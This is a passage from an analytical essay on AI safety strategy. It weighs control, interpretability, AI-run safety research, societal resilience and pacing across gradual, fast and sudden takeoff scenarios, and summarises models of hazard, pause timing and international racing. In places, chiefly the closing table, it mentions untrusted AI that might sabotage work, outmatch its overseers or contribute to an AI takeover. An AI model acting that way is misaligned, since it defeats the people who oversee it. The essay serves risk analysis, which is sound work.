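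The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If success grew with the square root of effort, the fast scenario would contribute only about 1.4 times as much. If returns didn't diminish at all, the likelier scenario would contribute more, by a ratio of seven to three. There may also be a threshold. If a solution takes 500 units and the fast scenario will only ever have about 100, one more unit there achieves nothing. A commenter on the 2014 post asked whether the argument depended on the chances of success in this way. The reply was that this should make only a modest difference, because nobody knows with much confidence how hard the problem is.

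The other two assumptions matter less in this example. If the future were worth 50% more in the gradual scenario, roughly the upper end of Forethought's estimates for a later date, the fast scenario's advantage would fall from 4.3 to 2.9. If the two scenarios were equally likely, the advantage would rise to 10. Anyone who trusts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts should probably give the fast scenario more than a 30% chance.

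"Fast" here covers both the fast-continuous scenario and the sudden jump, which is a serious simplification. Work on today's language models has a fair chance of applying if progress is fast but continuous, and very little chance if there is a sudden jump. A lab should assign each scenario its own probability before it uses the formula to choose between, for example, better monitors and theory.

### Paying to change the scenario

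Control, interpretability, AI-run research and resilience all take the probabilities as given. Pacing tries to change them, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended.

The same model gives a rough estimate of the value of shifting probability from the fast scenario to the gradual one. With logarithmic returns, the gradual scenario is better by ln(1,000) − ln(100), or about 2.3, so shifting one percentage point gains 0.023. A unit of work aimed only at the fast scenario gains 0.003. The shift is therefore worth nearly eight units of that work, or 8% of all the work others would do in the fast scenario, so pacing can be a good bet even if it changes the odds only slightly.

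This calculation assumes that a slower takeoff attracts the other 900 units of effort. If labs slow down and nobody uses the extra time, much of the benefit disappears. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, therefore proposes defining pacing partly by where the resources go. If automated AI research passed a danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI, making models safer or strengthening society's defences, which would help supply the other bets with resources.

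### How danger accumulates

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan tries to quantify the effects of delay. The model assumes that a lab gives 5% of its compute to safety during an 18-month takeoff, and it starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. That probability is a judgment from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan also mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher gave a much lower estimate, 5% to 10%.

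Gan describes the danger as a hazard, meaning the chance per month that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. Hazards add up over time. At 1% a month, the total hazard after a year is 0.12, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. The probability is slightly below 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once. A 75% probability corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39.

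Some of the risk comes from running a dangerous model, and this part grows with every month the model runs. The rest comes from each step up to a stronger model. A slower lab takes the same steps but runs dangerous models for more months, so delay reduces the total risk only if safety research removes more risk than the extra months add.

In the model, a month of safety research at the usual 5% removes about 8% of all later hazard. A year's pause at the start of takeoff would leave 36% of the later hazard, lowering the total from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause adds 0.02, because the first model isn't very dangerous, and the new total of 0.51 gives a 40% chance of catastrophe. But Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, which is the AI Futures Project's estimate for a strict safety regime, so the result isn't evidence that a pause would work.

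The model is more useful for deciding when to pause. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three months of takeoff, when capability rises fastest. A pause at the start can reduce nearly all of the hazard. After about month 16, a pause at the usual safety share adds more danger than it removes, because the current AI model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains to reduce.

Waiting a while can still be right if early lessons don't carry over well. Gan tries a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff and half of the earliest knowledge is lost. If the lab moves its capability compute into safety research during a year-long pause, the best time to start the pause is around month 9. That leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The difference is small, so a lab that is unsure when to pause adds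 little risk by pausing early.

If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the delay means the lab spends longer with dangerous models. This is close to Anthropic's pessimistic case, in which the right response is to stop before those models exist.

Pacing also reduces the value customers receive. Gan looks at policies that cap the monthly hazard and delay no milestone by more than a year. Under these policies, customers lose 4% to 13% of the value they would have received over five years, depending on how productive safety research is guaranteed to be. Over the first two years, they lose between about half and all of that period's value. A company with impatient shareholders will probably care more about the two-year figure.

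In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan finds that slowing every lab down would reduce the risk of catastrophe much more than spending more on safety at the same speed. If every lab raised its safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. A common rule that slowed all of them, stretching takeoff from 18 months to 69, would reduce it to 4%. Both results depend on the same uncertain inputs, including sharply diminishing returns to safety compute.

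### What the proposed delays would buy

The waits that labs and lawmakers are discussing are much shorter than a year. Suppose a lab builds a new generation of models every 120 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 12%, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation by at most 50% to 75%. The effect could be smaller because developers can do other work in the meantime. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a similar proposal that explicitly lets a lab continue training a model while it waits, partly to avoid an overhang of unused methods.

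The forecasting group's own model predicts that waiting would cause modest delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, with other research continuing, gains only two or three days. All of these estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

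Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

The AI Futures Project thinks that even people who doubt a fast takeoff may accept a waiting period, because it has little effect when progress is slow. A compute cap takes effect immediately, whether or not takeoff turns out to be fast. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the two, using the cap for an immediate slowdown and the waiting period for its longer-term benefits.

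### Rivals that don't slow down

The usual objection to pacing is that less careful rivals will catch up and build the same dangerous AI slightly later. Amodei accepts part of this objection. He wants to slow down but opposes a full stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

In a race between companies, the objection is a good argument against relying on any of them to slow down voluntarily. In Gan's model of three racing labs, when one lab alone adopts the safer pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets much less of the benefit than it would from a common rule. Anthropic's wait may therefore matter more for showing that such a rule is workable than for the time it gains. Lifland also values the wait as practice.

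A country that leads in AI can delay a little without losing its lead, but not for long. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds these estimates into a model where the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. The follower has less to copy as the gap closes, but with as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

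Parrack (2026) offers a more optimistic reply in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and that compute increasingly substitutes for researchers and other staff. In Parrack's view, the United States can therefore give up a few months of its lead and still speed up again if it has to. The argument is weaker if export controls fail, since China could then buy the chips it lacks.

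Rivals also complicate when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would like most of the delay to come late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. Gan finds that this can be a mistake if the follower keeps racing. A monthly risk cap and a rule against using the newest models for research both reduce the danger from the leader's own AI, but in Gan's model they raise the danger to the world, because the follower catches up while both sides have very capable systems. Limits on compute spread the delay over the whole takeoff. Amodei's waiting period is a milder form of the rule against using the newest models, so it would be much safer if rivals adopted it too.

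An international agreement could provide more time, but it gets harder to maintain. Both countries continue to acquire chips during a pause, so either could catch up faster if it secretly restarted. In Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. Cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than either figure. If so, research into less expensive ways of monitoring other countries' data centres may be among the most valuable work for pacing.

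### The five bets compared

The table rates each bet by how much it would help in a given scenario. A lab would still have to weigh each rating by the scenario's probability and by how much work others are already doing on that bet. Control and AI-run research are the hardest to rate in the fast-continuous scenario, because a fast takeoff makes them both more necessary and less reliable.

| Safety bet | Gradual | Fast-continuous | Sudden jump |
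|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Medium: it prevents sabotage for years, but people have time to do more of the research themselves | High: it lets a lab use AI it doesn't trust during the few months when that matters most | Low: the new system outmatches its overseers almost immediately |
| Interpretability | High: researchers can finish the basic science and test it on many generations of models | Medium: partial tools improve monitoring, but full understanding probably comes too late | Low: the work must be complete beforehand and may not fit a new kind of system |
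| AI-run safety research | Medium: it adds to human research, and people have time to find its mistakes | High: nothing else can supply enough research, though people may be unable to check it all | Low: it helps only with problems that AI can solve before the jump |
| Societal resilience | High: institutions have years to repair software and build stockpiles, which are useful even if AI stalls | Medium: early stockpiles and automatic patching help, but most institutions adapt too slowly | Low: only the protection of a few critical targets and the power to shut systems down are likely to matter |
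| Pacing | Low: society already has time, and delay postpones the benefits of AI | High: each extra month allows more safety research, especially if rivals slow down too | Medium: a halt beforehand could prevent the jump, but slowing down afterwards is too late, and compute limits may miss a system that needs few chips |
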